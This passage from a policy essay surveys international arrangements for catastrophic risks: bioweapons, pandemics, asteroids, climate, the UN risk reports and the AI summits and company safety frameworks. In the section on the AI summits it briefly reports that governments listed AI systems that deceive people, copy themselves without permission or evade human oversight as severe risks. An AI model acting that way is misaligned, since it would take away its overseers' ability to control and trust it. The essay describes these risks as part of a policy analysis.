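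A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council. Russia made the first such formal complaint in 2022, against the United States and Ukraine, and the Council declined to investigate. The same year, members set up a working group with compliance and verification on its agenda, but it has not produced an inspection regime. Separately, a 2004 Security Council resolution obliges every state to keep biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups.

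Recent warnings about mirror life suggest a gap in international arrangements that inspectors alone would not close. The molecules of living things have a handedness, as gloves do. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards such cells, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that few natural predators could eat them, so an escaped strain might spread through people, animals and plants. They thought that building one was at least a decade away and urged that nobody try unless new evidence showed it to be safe.

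Rhodes and Kemp note that the convention's members have repeatedly confirmed that it covers new technology. But its ban depends on purpose. It prohibits building a mirror bacterium as a weapon but apparently not out of scientific curiosity, although an escape could be equally harmful. Prevention is close to a weakest-link problem, because even if most scientists pledged not to build mirror bacteria, the outcome would depend on those who had not pledged.

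### Pandemics

Until 2005, the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, member states extended this requirement to any event that might become an international health emergency. WHO still cannot enter a country uninvited or fine a government for concealing an outbreak.

Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the breakdown of sharing in 2006 and 2007 led WHO to create an influenza framework that includes stocks of vaccines and treatments for developing countries.

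The Pandemic Agreement would extend a similar exchange to other diseases. Governments began work on it in December 2021 in response to Covid-19 and held 13 formal rounds of negotiation (IISD, 2025). The World Health Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 20 May 2025 (WHO, *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly*, 2025). No country has been able to sign it. Signing can start only once the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect (PAHO, 2025).

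Under the planned annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating drug companies would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they were produced during a pandemic, according to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026). Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement, adds that companies would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest at affordable prices. This would partly settle who gets the antidotes first, a question that Bostrom's idea of a public good left open. But negotiators have yet to define a participating manufacturer, so nobody can say how much of the world's production the 20% would apply to.

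The annex was due in May 2026, but member states have postponed it to May 2027. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 they were still discussing which pathogens it should cover, what a government must do when it finds one, and which laboratories and databases would take part. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports progress and a renewed commitment to the 2027 date. WHO's director-general told delegates that they needed to finish before the next pandemic.

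The United States will not join the agreement. Its health secretary told the 2025 Assembly "we're not going to participate in that" (UN Geneva, 2025), and the American government says it left WHO on 22 January 2026. The agreement would not give WHO the power to order lockdowns or compulsory vaccination, even in member countries.

### Asteroids, and the case of 2024 YR4

In 1998, four years before Bostrom's paper, NASA began an effort to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, because an impact by one that size could cool the whole planet. In February 2013 an undetected asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured well over a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. Later that year the UN General Assembly endorsed two new groups, which a UN committee had been preparing since before the explosion. Neither group can give orders to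 governments. The International Asteroid Warning Network links observatories and issues alerts, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together space agencies that could help deflect an asteroid.

The International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group used their procedures for asteroid 2024 YR4. A telescope in Chile discovered it on 27 December 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth, and automated systems soon found a small chance that it would hit on 22 December 2032. It was then estimated to be 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to be an existential threat. Under thresholds the two groups had agreed in advance, the network issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of impact, and the advisory group starts considering options at 1% for an object larger than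 50 metres that could hit within 50 years.

| Date | NASA's estimated chance of impact | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | None yet | Discovery |
| 29 January 2025 | 1.3% | Formal notification by the warning network |
| 7 February | 2.3% | Further observations |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Highest estimate |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations reduce the risk |
| 20 February | 0.28% | Below the notification threshold |
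| 24 February | 0.004% | All-clear for Earth |

The estimated chance of impact more than doubled before it fell almost to zero, which is normal as an orbit becomes better known. Suppose the asteroid is equally likely to pass through any point on a line that includes the Earth, which is about 12,700 km across. A 1% chance of impact corresponds to a line 1.27 million km long, and a 3.1% chance to one about 410,000 km long. New measurements shorten the line. As long as the Earth is still on it, the Earth takes up a larger share, so the chance rises. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. (Real calculations give more weight to the middle of the range than to its ends.) The rising estimate was therefore compatible with an eventual miss, which was still by far the most likely outcome at 3.1%.

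The mission group met in Vienna soon after the notification and decided that it was too early to recommend a deflection. It planned to reconsider in the spring, shortly before the asteroid was due to fade from view until 2028. Detection and communication had worked, but the case ended before anyone had to choose a mission, pay for it or accept the blame if a failed deflection moved the impact point from one country to another. NASA had shown in 2022 that deflection was possible, by crashing a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortening its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

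Rhodes and Kemp judge the arrangements good at finding and tracking asteroids but weak at preparing for an impact. They also worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. NASA, for example, pays for much of the search. Relying on one partner is less alarming for asteroid defence than for most hazards, because asteroid defence is close to a best-effort good, which one capable country can provide for everyone, but it still needs continued funding.

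### Climate

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change dates from 1992. Its Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which let each choose its own target. Members must report on their progress, but there is no penalty for missing a target. Barrett's models of self-enforcing treaties would predict this exchange of stronger commitments for wider participation. The United States nevertheless left the Paris Agreement for a second time in January 2026.

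In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024*, Rockström, Obura and colleagues (2024) estimate that the world is on a path to about 2.7°C of warming by 2100 and call a temporary overshoot of the 1.5°C target close to inevitable. The runaway warming on Bostrom's list would require feedbacks far stronger than those expected at such temperatures. The treaties contain very little to address that case. Rhodes and Kemp find that they focus on average outcomes and have no dedicated mechanism for responding rapidly if the climate approaches a tipping point, beyond which large changes would continue by themselves.

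### Nanotechnology and physics experiments

No treaty covers molecular nanotechnology, the hazard Bostrom feared most. The Foresight Institute had published voluntary guidelines for it in 2000, including the principle that self-copying machines should be unable to reproduce in the wild. Governments and standards bodies have since written many rules on nanomaterials, but these deal with the toxicity of small particles in products such as paint and sunscreen. The Biological Weapons Convention would not obviously help either, because it applies to biological agents and toxins, and a self-copying machine with no biological parts might be neither.

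Nobody has built a machine of the kind Bostrom feared. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularised the danger, and Chris Phoenix argued in 2004 that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. States may therefore be right not to have used diplomats' time on a treaty. But if the technology arrived quickly, they would start without inspectors or even an agreed definition of what to ban.

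Physics laboratories have mostly reviewed themselves. Before a new collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States in 2000, its director asked a panel of physicists whether collisions could create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. The main argument for safety was that cosmic rays have hit the Earth with comparable or greater energy for billions of years without destroying it. One objection was that the products of cosmic ray collisions fly off into space, whereas a collider might produce some slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap. The 2008 panel answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap even the fast products, yet these stars survive.

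This is strong evidence, but most of the panel worked for CERN. Opponents went to court in Hawaii and Strasbourg in 2008 and failed to stop the Large Hadron Collider. Independence matters because the review itself may contain a mistake, as the philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues pointed out in 2010. As an invented example, suppose that a panel puts the risk at one in a billion, that one review in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the true risk in those cases is one in ten thousand. The flawed cases then contribute a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the published figure. A second team of outsiders could reduce that part of the risk, but a more precise estimate from the first team would not. The watchdog Bostrom proposed does not exist at the international level.

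### The survey by Kemp and Rhodes

Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, compared international arrangements for eight hazards and two drivers, conditions that make catastrophe more likely. The hazards were AI, asteroid impact, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), unknown risks, nuclear war and volcanic super-eruptions. Nanotechnology and physics experiments were not included. The drivers were ecological collapse and inequality. A hazard qualified if it could plausibly kill at least 10% of the world's population, a much lower threshold than Bostrom's.

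For each hazard, Rhodes and Kemp mapped the relevant treaties, organisations, expert networks and voluntary schemes, then listed what these covered and what they missed. They aimed for a representative picture rather than a complete one. They did not score the hazards on a common scale, so their comparisons rest on judgement.

*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020) found clusters of dedicated rules for nuclear war, climate change, and the group containing pandemics and biological and chemical weapons, but often doubted that the rules worked. Its summary reports more gaps than effective policy for the other five hazards, and also for inequality and much of ecological collapse. This is too harsh a description of asteroid policy, since the body of the survey rates detection and tracking as good. The gaps are clearer for solar geoengineering. The most direct restraint is a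 1976 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification, which covers only military applications. A 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity amounts to a moratorium on large-scale projects, but it is not binding, and the United States is not a party to that convention.

One of their suggestions is a "tail risk treaty", under which governments would agree in advance to step up action when specified warning signs appeared. The 1% thresholds for asteroids already work roughly this way, though they trigger only a warning and a discussion.

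| Hazard | In place by 2002 | Added since | Power to inspect or compel | Main failure by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | NPT, IAEA inspections | More states accept the 1997 protocol | Inspections, referral to the Security Council | Four nuclear-armed states outside |
| US and Russian arsenals | START I | New START, now expired | None | No binding limits |
| Engineered pathogens | 1972 convention | 2004 resolution on non-state groups | Complaint to the Security Council, no routine inspections | Cheating is hard to detect |
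| Pandemics | Reporting of three diseases | 2005 rules, 2025 agreement | Duty to report, no penalties | Annex unfinished |
| Asteroids | NASA search | Warning network, mission group | None | Little preparation for an impact |
| Climate | 1992 convention, Kyoto Protocol | Paris Agreement | Duty to report, no penalties | Warming set to pass the target |
| Nanotechnology | Voluntary guidelines | Rules on particle toxicity | None over self-copying machines | No treaty |
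| Physics experiments | Laboratory reviews | Further CERN reviews | None internationally | No independent watchdog |

International work on these dangers began before Bostrom's paper and before international work on AI. States banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war in 1925, and the nuclear, biological and climate treaties all predate his paper. Most additions to these arrangements responded to problems in a single field. Iraq's hidden nuclear programme led to stronger inspections, SARS to wider reporting of disease, and Covid-19 to the Pandemic Agreement. Governments were learning from disasters, as Bostrom said they usually do, but these were small enough to survive. Each reform was also left to the officials and experts responsible for that hazard, and in 2019 Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophic risks or coordinate the response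 to them.

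## United Nations risk reports and emergency planning

In 2021 UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a regular report on global risks and an "Emergency Platform" to bring governments and agencies together in a crisis too broad for any one of them. Both would cover every kind of danger, which makes them the closest thing yet to the general framework in Bostrom's paper. The UN has since published two risk reports. All that remains of the Emergency Platform is a promise of internal procedures, which the UN did not list as finished a month after their deadline.

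### How the idea reached the UN

After 2002, the argument for treating extreme risks together appeared mostly in books and journals. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Richard Posner, an American appeals court judge, discussed asteroid impacts, climate change, bioterrorism and collider accidents together and tried to apply cost-benefit analysis to them. Bostrom restated his case in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He added that even a world government would capture only a small fraction of the benefits of preventing extinction, because most would go to people not yet born.

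Finland's foreign ministry paid for an attempt to turn the idea into proposals for diplomats. In the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar and five co-authors started from more than 100 proposals, which had come out of three workshops in Oxford and Helsinki. With help from over 50 researchers and policymakers, they chose three:

- international rules for research on solar geoengineering;
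- international plans and exercises for pandemics caused by engineered pathogens;
- efforts to build attention to, and support for, existential risk reduction.

For the last of these, their options ranged from declarations, reports and training courses to political representation for future generations and a UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction. Their overview of the main risks includes AI, but none of the three recommendations deals with it specifically.

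The 2017 paper uses Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk almost word for word, including the phrase "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". It also sorts risks by scope and severity in a grid like his and repeats his argument that countries will underinvest in a global public good.

For *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (2020), Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson searched the UN Digital Library for discussions of existential risks and counted the mentions of each hazard. Nuclear war accounted for 67 of the 97 mentions (69%). Other existential risks, and existential risks as a category, rarely came up.

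UN officials had written a great deal about pandemics and climate change without calling them existential, so a search for terms related to extinction would miss most of it. Counting mentions also gives a passing remark in a speech as much weight as a resolution. Boyd and Wilson's figures are therefore a poor measure of how much work the UN did on each hazard, though they are good evidence that its documents seldom treated existential risks as a class.

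Guterres published *Our Common Agenda* on 10 September 2021, after member states asked him for recommendations to mark the UN's 75th anniversary. Besides the risk report and the Emergency Platform, he proposed a Futures Lab, an envoy for future generations, a declaration on their interests, and a new role for the UN's dormant Trusteeship Council as a forum to act on their behalf. He wanted institutions to be ready for "potentially more extreme, or even existential, threats" than Covid-19.

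The UN had asked the philosopher Toby Ord for advice. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and had published a book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, the year before. *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* (finm and ab, 2021), written for readers in the effective altruism movement, gives the fullest account of his part. Ord stressed that "future generations" does not just mean today's young people, and that international institutions should start to deal with risks worse than Covid-19, including existential ones. Both points are in Guterres' text, but the UN consulted many other people, so this does not prove that Ord's advice produced the wording. His advice is the best-documented link between the 2002 paper and the UN, though it connects the UN to a colleague of Bostrom's rather than to the paper itself.

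Other similarities are weaker evidence. Three of the 2017 options (declarations, reports and representation for future generations) have close counterparts in *Our Common Agenda*. But UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a declaration on future generations in 1997, Wales already had a Future Generations Commissioner, and the World Economic Forum had published yearly risk reports since 2006. Guterres could have borrowed from any of them. He did not propose the UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction, the 2017 option that would have been hardest to trace to another source.

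He also argued that a failure to provide global public goods leaves the world with global public "bads". This resembles Bostrom's argument, but the UN may have influenced Bostrom here, since he had cited a UN Development Programme book for the concept.

The UN took up the word "existential" more readily than Bostrom's definition of it. In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres also described large-scale disinformation as "an existential risk to humanity". As finm and ab objected, this stretches the term a long way.

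### How the UN made its first Global Risk Report

The United Nations (2024) told survey participants that the first report would come out before the Summit of the Future in September 2024. It came out in July 2025, when its newest survey answers were more than a year old.

To decide which risks to ask about, the United Nations (2024) reviewed more than 40 existing risk reports and listed over 100 risks. Researchers at the University of Denver then defined each one, estimated how likely it was to occur by 2050 and analysed its possible effects. More than 20 specialists from UN bodies reviewed the resulting shortlist. After consultations that ended in February 2024, Guterres' executive committee approved a final list of 28 risks.

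An online survey ran from February to May 2024. Respondents rated all 28 risks from 1 to 7 on likelihood by 2050 and on severity, and said when they expected each to do serious harm. Each respondent also assessed five randomly chosen risks, rating how well multilateral institutions could spot the danger in advance, make it less likely and limit the damage. The preparedness score was the average of these three ratings. Because each person assessed only five risks this way, each risk received an average of at most about 200 preparedness assessments.

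The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, from 136 countries. It discarded most of the others because the respondents had left too many questions blank.

| Risk | Importance score | Rank out of 28 | Preparedness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 37.2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 35.4 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Large-scale war | 32.6 | 10 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 32.1 | 12 | 4.2 |
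| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 | 16 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 | 17 | 4.1 |
| Growth of armed and criminal groups | 30.8 | 18 | 3.9 |
| Technology-driven concentration of power | 30.8 | 19 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 23.4 | 28 | 3.6 |

AI and frontier technologies ranked 17th in importance, though only 1.6 points behind large-scale war in tenth place, and had the eighth-lowest preparedness score. Forty-two percent of respondents expected them to begin causing serious harm within one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk. AI made the top ten in two of the seven regions, one covering eastern and south-eastern Asia and the other North Africa and western Asia.

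The UN combined the two scores to pick out 11 "global vulnerabilities", risks that were important but for which institutions were poorly prepared. The list includes AI and technology-driven concentration of power. It leaves out the growth of armed and criminal groups, although that risk ranked one place higher in importance than concentration of power and had a lower preparedness score. No consistent cut-off on the two scores would include concentration of power and exclude armed and criminal groups, so some other judgement must have gone into the list.

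The UN's new Futures Lab then wrote four scenarios running to 2050, each with a different degree of international cooperation. None ends in human extinction. In the worst, countries abandon their climate commitments, ice shelves collapse and cooperation ends. In the second, institutions stay as they are, and a fake video of one country preparing to attack an ally spreads distrust. In the third, improved cooperation contains a new pandemic, and in the best, governments and companies reverse a worldwide cybersecurity breakdown within hours. Because the hazard also differs between scenarios, readers cannot tell how much of the improvement in outcomes is due to cooperation.

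### What perceptions can show about extinction

Ratings like these are useful for learning what governments and organisations might support. When asked who could best reduce each risk, respondents most often chose joint action by several governments (2,802 mentions, against 1,577 for the next option). The obstacle they named most often was weak governance or coordination (1,568 mentions), followed by lack of political consensus (1,388). Inadequate funding received only 640 mentions. These answers suggest that many people would sympathise with Bostrom's call for an international framework.

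But the UN largely surveyed people with some stake in it, who are more likely than most to favour international action. It approached officials, UN staff, UN-accredited campaign groups and companies in the UN's business network, along with academics and risk specialists. Only 83 of the 1,111 respondents answered on behalf of a member state, and 46% of all respondents were in Europe or North America.

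The questions themselves are a bigger problem for assessing extinction risk. The UN defined a global risk as something that would have "a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet". This definition covers both a deep recession and human extinction. The severity scale stops at 7, "extremely severe impact", so a pandemic that killed 100 million people and one that killed everyone could get the same score.

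The importance score makes this worse. The published numbers are consistent with multiplying likelihood by severity, which would give a maximum of 49. A respondent who believes that AI has a one in twenty chance of killing everyone by 2050 might rate it 2 for likelihood and 7 for severity, for a score of 14. A harm that is certain to happen but only moderately severe would score 7 × 4 = 28. The score of 14 would put extinction below even the space-based events at the bottom of the UN's table, although a one in twenty chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

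The UN also did not ask about extinction by AI. It defined the AI risk as covering adverse effects of technological progress and gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples, while noting that there are others. A respondent worried about losing control of a superintelligent machine and one worried about biased hiring software would have answered the same question, and nobody can separate their answers.

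Respondents thought institutions were least prepared for a "space-based event", a category that combines asteroid impacts with solar storms and other disruptions. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how prepared they were for asteroids, for which the warning network was already working.

In *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres had planned to draw on outside experts for his risk report, and finm and ab thought this arrangement might come to resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose scientists assess the published evidence. Such a panel could have asked for the probability of extinction from each hazard and examined the reasons behind the answers. The answers would still have been uncertain, since there are no past human extinctions to provide data, but they would have been estimates of the relevant risk.

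### The second report

The UN had promised a second Global Risk Report by December 2026 and released it early, on 15 September. It surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for the report. The report is easy to confuse with the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, a separate publication from January 2026 that also used a survey of over 1,300 people.

Inaction on climate change remained the most important risk. Concern about AI and frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, had risen sharply. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* adds that respondents thought the multilateral system was least prepared for technological threats. They also expected a large-scale war much sooner than respondents had in 2024, with 36% expecting it to affect a significant share of humanity within a year and 76% within seven years.

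War also climbed 16 places in the ranking of how soon respondents expected each risk to materialise, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war*. The importance ranking was separate, and war could have climbed no more than nine places there because it was tenth in 2024.

The United Nations found that the perceived importance of pandemics and biological threats had fallen more than that of any other risk, and it attributed this to attention shifting in the six years since Covid-19. The danger itself probably did not shrink, because the warning about mirror bacteria came out between the two surveys. According to allAfrica, the UN cautioned that a lower rank for some environmental risks means they have become less visible, and that less visible problems often lose funding.

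Surveys are a particularly weak guide to existential risks, because their rankings follow recent experience and nobody can have experienced an existential catastrophe. If governments set their budgets by such rankings, they would spend the most on preventing a repeat of whatever had just happened.

### From the Emergency Platform to Action 54

Guterres set out his emergency plan in more detail in the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda Policy Brief 2* (2023). As Kosolapova explains, he described the Emergency Platform as "a set of protocols that could be activated" when a complex global shock occurred. It would have no permanent staff or building. He wanted the General Assembly to give him standing authority to convene it, so that he would not have to seek permission during a crisis. His examples of shocks ranged from pandemics and cyberattacks to major events in outer space, and he also allowed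 for unforeseen events, which a patchwork of treaties cannot do.

The Secretary-General can already bring people together without a new mandate. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Guterres set up a Global Crisis Response Group to address its effects on food, energy and finance. With a standing arrangement, the response would have been faster and governments would have known in advance what to expect. But it would also have let one official decide when an emergency had begun, which many governments were reluctant to allow.

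Member states negotiated over the idea as part of the Pact for the Future, a broad political declaration for the September 2024 summit. Shortly before the summit, the Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) noted that criticism of the platform had already changed the drafts. The think tank expected any agreement to leave open who could trigger a platform and what resources it would have.

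States adopted the Pact by consensus on 22 September 2024. In its opening paragraphs they warned of "rising catastrophic and existential risks", so the UN's members had now formally agreed to the language of the 2002 paper. Action 54, on global shocks, is much more cautious. In the clause addressed to Guterres, reproduced in the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, states ask him to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities and in consultation with Member States". His proposals must not duplicate the work of the UN's main organs or its emergency agencies. The clause does not mention an Emergency Platform or give him standing authority to convene one.

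In the first Global Risk Report, Guterres promised that by December 2025 he would finalise standard operating procedures for anticipating and responding to complex global shocks.

| Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Global Risk Report | Before September 2024 | Released in July 2025 |
| Internal task team on global shocks | 30 April 2025 | Completed |
| Short paper mapping existing mechanisms | 30 June 2025 | Completed |
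| Consultation with member states | Last quarter of 2025 | No result listed in January 2026 |
| Standard operating procedures | December 2025 | Not listed as finished in January 2026 |
| Second Global Risk Report | December 2026 | Released on 15 September 2026 |

In January 2026, the UN's page on Action 54(a) still listed the consultation as planned for late 2025, so staff may have neglected to update it. But no announcement of finished procedures seems to have followed. IISD reports that officials and member states met on 27 February 2026 to examine progress on the Pact, which is due for review in 2028. Regroup Playbook's *The Secretary-General's Inbox* refers to the emergency platform only as a proposal in its list of priorities for the next Secretary-General. Guterres' term ends on 31 December 2026, so any unfinished work will pass to a successor who did not make the promise.

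If the UN finishes the procedures, they will mainly help with disasters that humanity can survive. An emergency meeting is useful once a pandemic has started to spread or a cyberattack has cut off power, but it would come too late for a self-copying machine that had already escaped. The procedures could still reduce existential risk indirectly, by stopping a smaller crisis from growing or from starting a war. The word "anticipation" in Guterres' promise allows for earlier action, but neither he nor the member states have said what would trigger it.

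### Money and authority

Neither Global Risk Report obliges governments to do anything, and the commitments at the end of the first bind only Guterres' own staff. The most immediate was a task team on misinformation and disinformation, which was told to concentrate on how these affect the UN's own work. Disinformation had ranked third in importance among the report's 28 dangers to humanity, and it was interfering with the UN's operations. It was a manageable place to start, but addressing it would do little to prevent extinction.

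The Pact is a political declaration, so a state that ignores it breaks no law. Only the Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, as it did in its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction. Since Action 54 confines Guterres to "existing authorities", the power to compel states stays with the Council and its five veto-holding members. They include the United States and China, the two leading developers of AI. A state that rejected any future safety rules would be hardest to compel if it were one of the five or an ally of one.

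Neither the risk reports nor Action 54 provides a dedicated fund or divides costs among countries. The money would have to come from the United Nations, which the Stimson Center's *Global Governance Innovation Report 2026* describes as being in an "extreme liquidity crisis". Hürriyet Daily News reported that 86% of respondents to the 2026 survey said funding for preventing and reducing risks was inadequate.

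States were more willing to create new institutions for AI. An annex to the same Pact called for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance, both within the UN.

Six UN agencies set up a joint disaster financing scheme at the climate conference in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform At COP31*. They hope to secure access to more than $3 billion by 2030 to protect 75 million people from climate shocks and natural hazards, partly by buying insurance. Insurers can price the risk of a drought from the record of earlier droughts. Existential risks have no such record and, at worst, would leave no one alive to receive a payout, so a scheme of this kind cannot simply be extended to cover them. Even for ordinary disasters, funds arranged in advance make up less than 2% of humanitarian finance.

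## AI summits and government-to-government talks

Before the UN set up its scientific panel and dialogue, Britain started a separate series of AI summits in 2023. Since then, the UN has co-hosted a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents. A government can withdraw from any of these arrangements without breaking a treaty.

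### What a summit can produce

Before a summit, officials negotiate a declaration that leaders or ministers then endorse. Parliaments do not ratify it, and like the Pact for the Future, it has no legal force. Companies may add pledges, and a country offers to host the next meeting. Governments would need a treaty or domestic laws to create binding rules, a budget or a team of inspectors.

Ministers and chief executives want something to announce at each summit, so they are more likely to keep a promise due by the next one than a promise with no deadline. But each host chooses its own agenda and may have little interest in what the previous host asked for.

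| Summit | Official name | Who endorsed the main text | Wording on extreme harm | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Models that could "evade human oversight" | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries | None | United States, Britain |
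| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 88 countries and organisations | None | No leading AI power |

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Signatories to its declaration, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might act against its makers' wishes. These passages describe global catastrophic risk rather than existential risk. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

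South Korea and Britain hosted a smaller meeting six months later, partly online. Ten countries and the EU endorsed a short leaders' declaration, and a larger group of ministers issued a statement more detailed than the Bletchley text. The ministers counted two abilities of an AI system as severe risks: helping non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also planned to develop proposals on thresholds, the points at which such risks become severe, before the next summit in France. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign the statement.

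President Macron and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They set no thresholds and did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. They praised the two earlier summits' work on safety and listed making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" among their priorities.

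The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The British government complained that the declaration was too vague about global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security.

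Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China. The signatories called secure, trustworthy and robust AI a foundation for trust and economic benefit. They approved of voluntary, industry-led measures but did not describe any disaster that those measures should prevent. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He could still support the declaration because it proposed no governance that would bind the United States. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

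### Whether safety lost ground

In their summit declarations, governments wrote about catastrophe in 2023, described it more precisely in 2024, and then dropped the subject. Investment and access took up much of the space. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI around the Paris summit, and India's technology minister reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges at New Delhi. Only one of the seven themes in the New Delhi declaration was security and trust. The others included skills, economic growth and access to computing resources.

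One possible explanation, based on Barrett's models, is that a text acceptable to 88 signatories has to require less of them than one written for 28. But the United States and China had both accepted the strong wording at Bletchley, so the number of signatories cannot explain the whole change. A new American administration hostile to AI regulation took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The hosts' interests also mattered. France wanted to attract AI companies, and India spoke for countries that worry more about lacking the technology than about losing control of it. That worry is reasonable for a government whose hospitals have no access to the best models, but it leads to a different agenda.

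The summits also produced more safety work than their declarations suggest. Several governments created AI safety institutes around the first two summits, and the Bletchley participants commissioned an international scientific report that continued after the official wording weakened. At the Seoul summit, companies made promises specific enough for outsiders to check.

### What companies promised at Seoul

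Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. Four more, including the chip-maker Nvidia, joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, about nine months away. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain how it would test models against them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. If nothing could bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also agreed to report publicly on how they were carrying this out, except where disclosure would increase the danger or reveal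 commercially sensitive information.

METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, so eight of the twenty companies, including all three Chinese signatories, had not produced one that it recognised. xAI met the deadline only with a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

The twelve frameworks also scored poorly when SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, assessed them late in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion from its competitors would have scored only 52%. Most of the companies had not stated in numbers how much risk they would accept or specified which capabilities would make them pause development, and most had no systematic way of looking for unknown dangers. The criteria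 are stricter than the commitments the companies signed at Seoul, so a low score does not prove that a company broke those commitments. But the missing numbers matter for the Seoul commitments too, because a company that has not said what level of risk is intolerable can always decide that it has not reached that level.

In the Seoul commitments, companies agreed to be transparent but did not agree how soon after a release they would publish test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety document for it some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. No government had given anyone the job of settling such disputes.

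The commitments are also open to the free-riding problem. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change publicly. As in Barrett's self-enforcing treaties, one company that abandons its safeguards could lead several others to weaken theirs.

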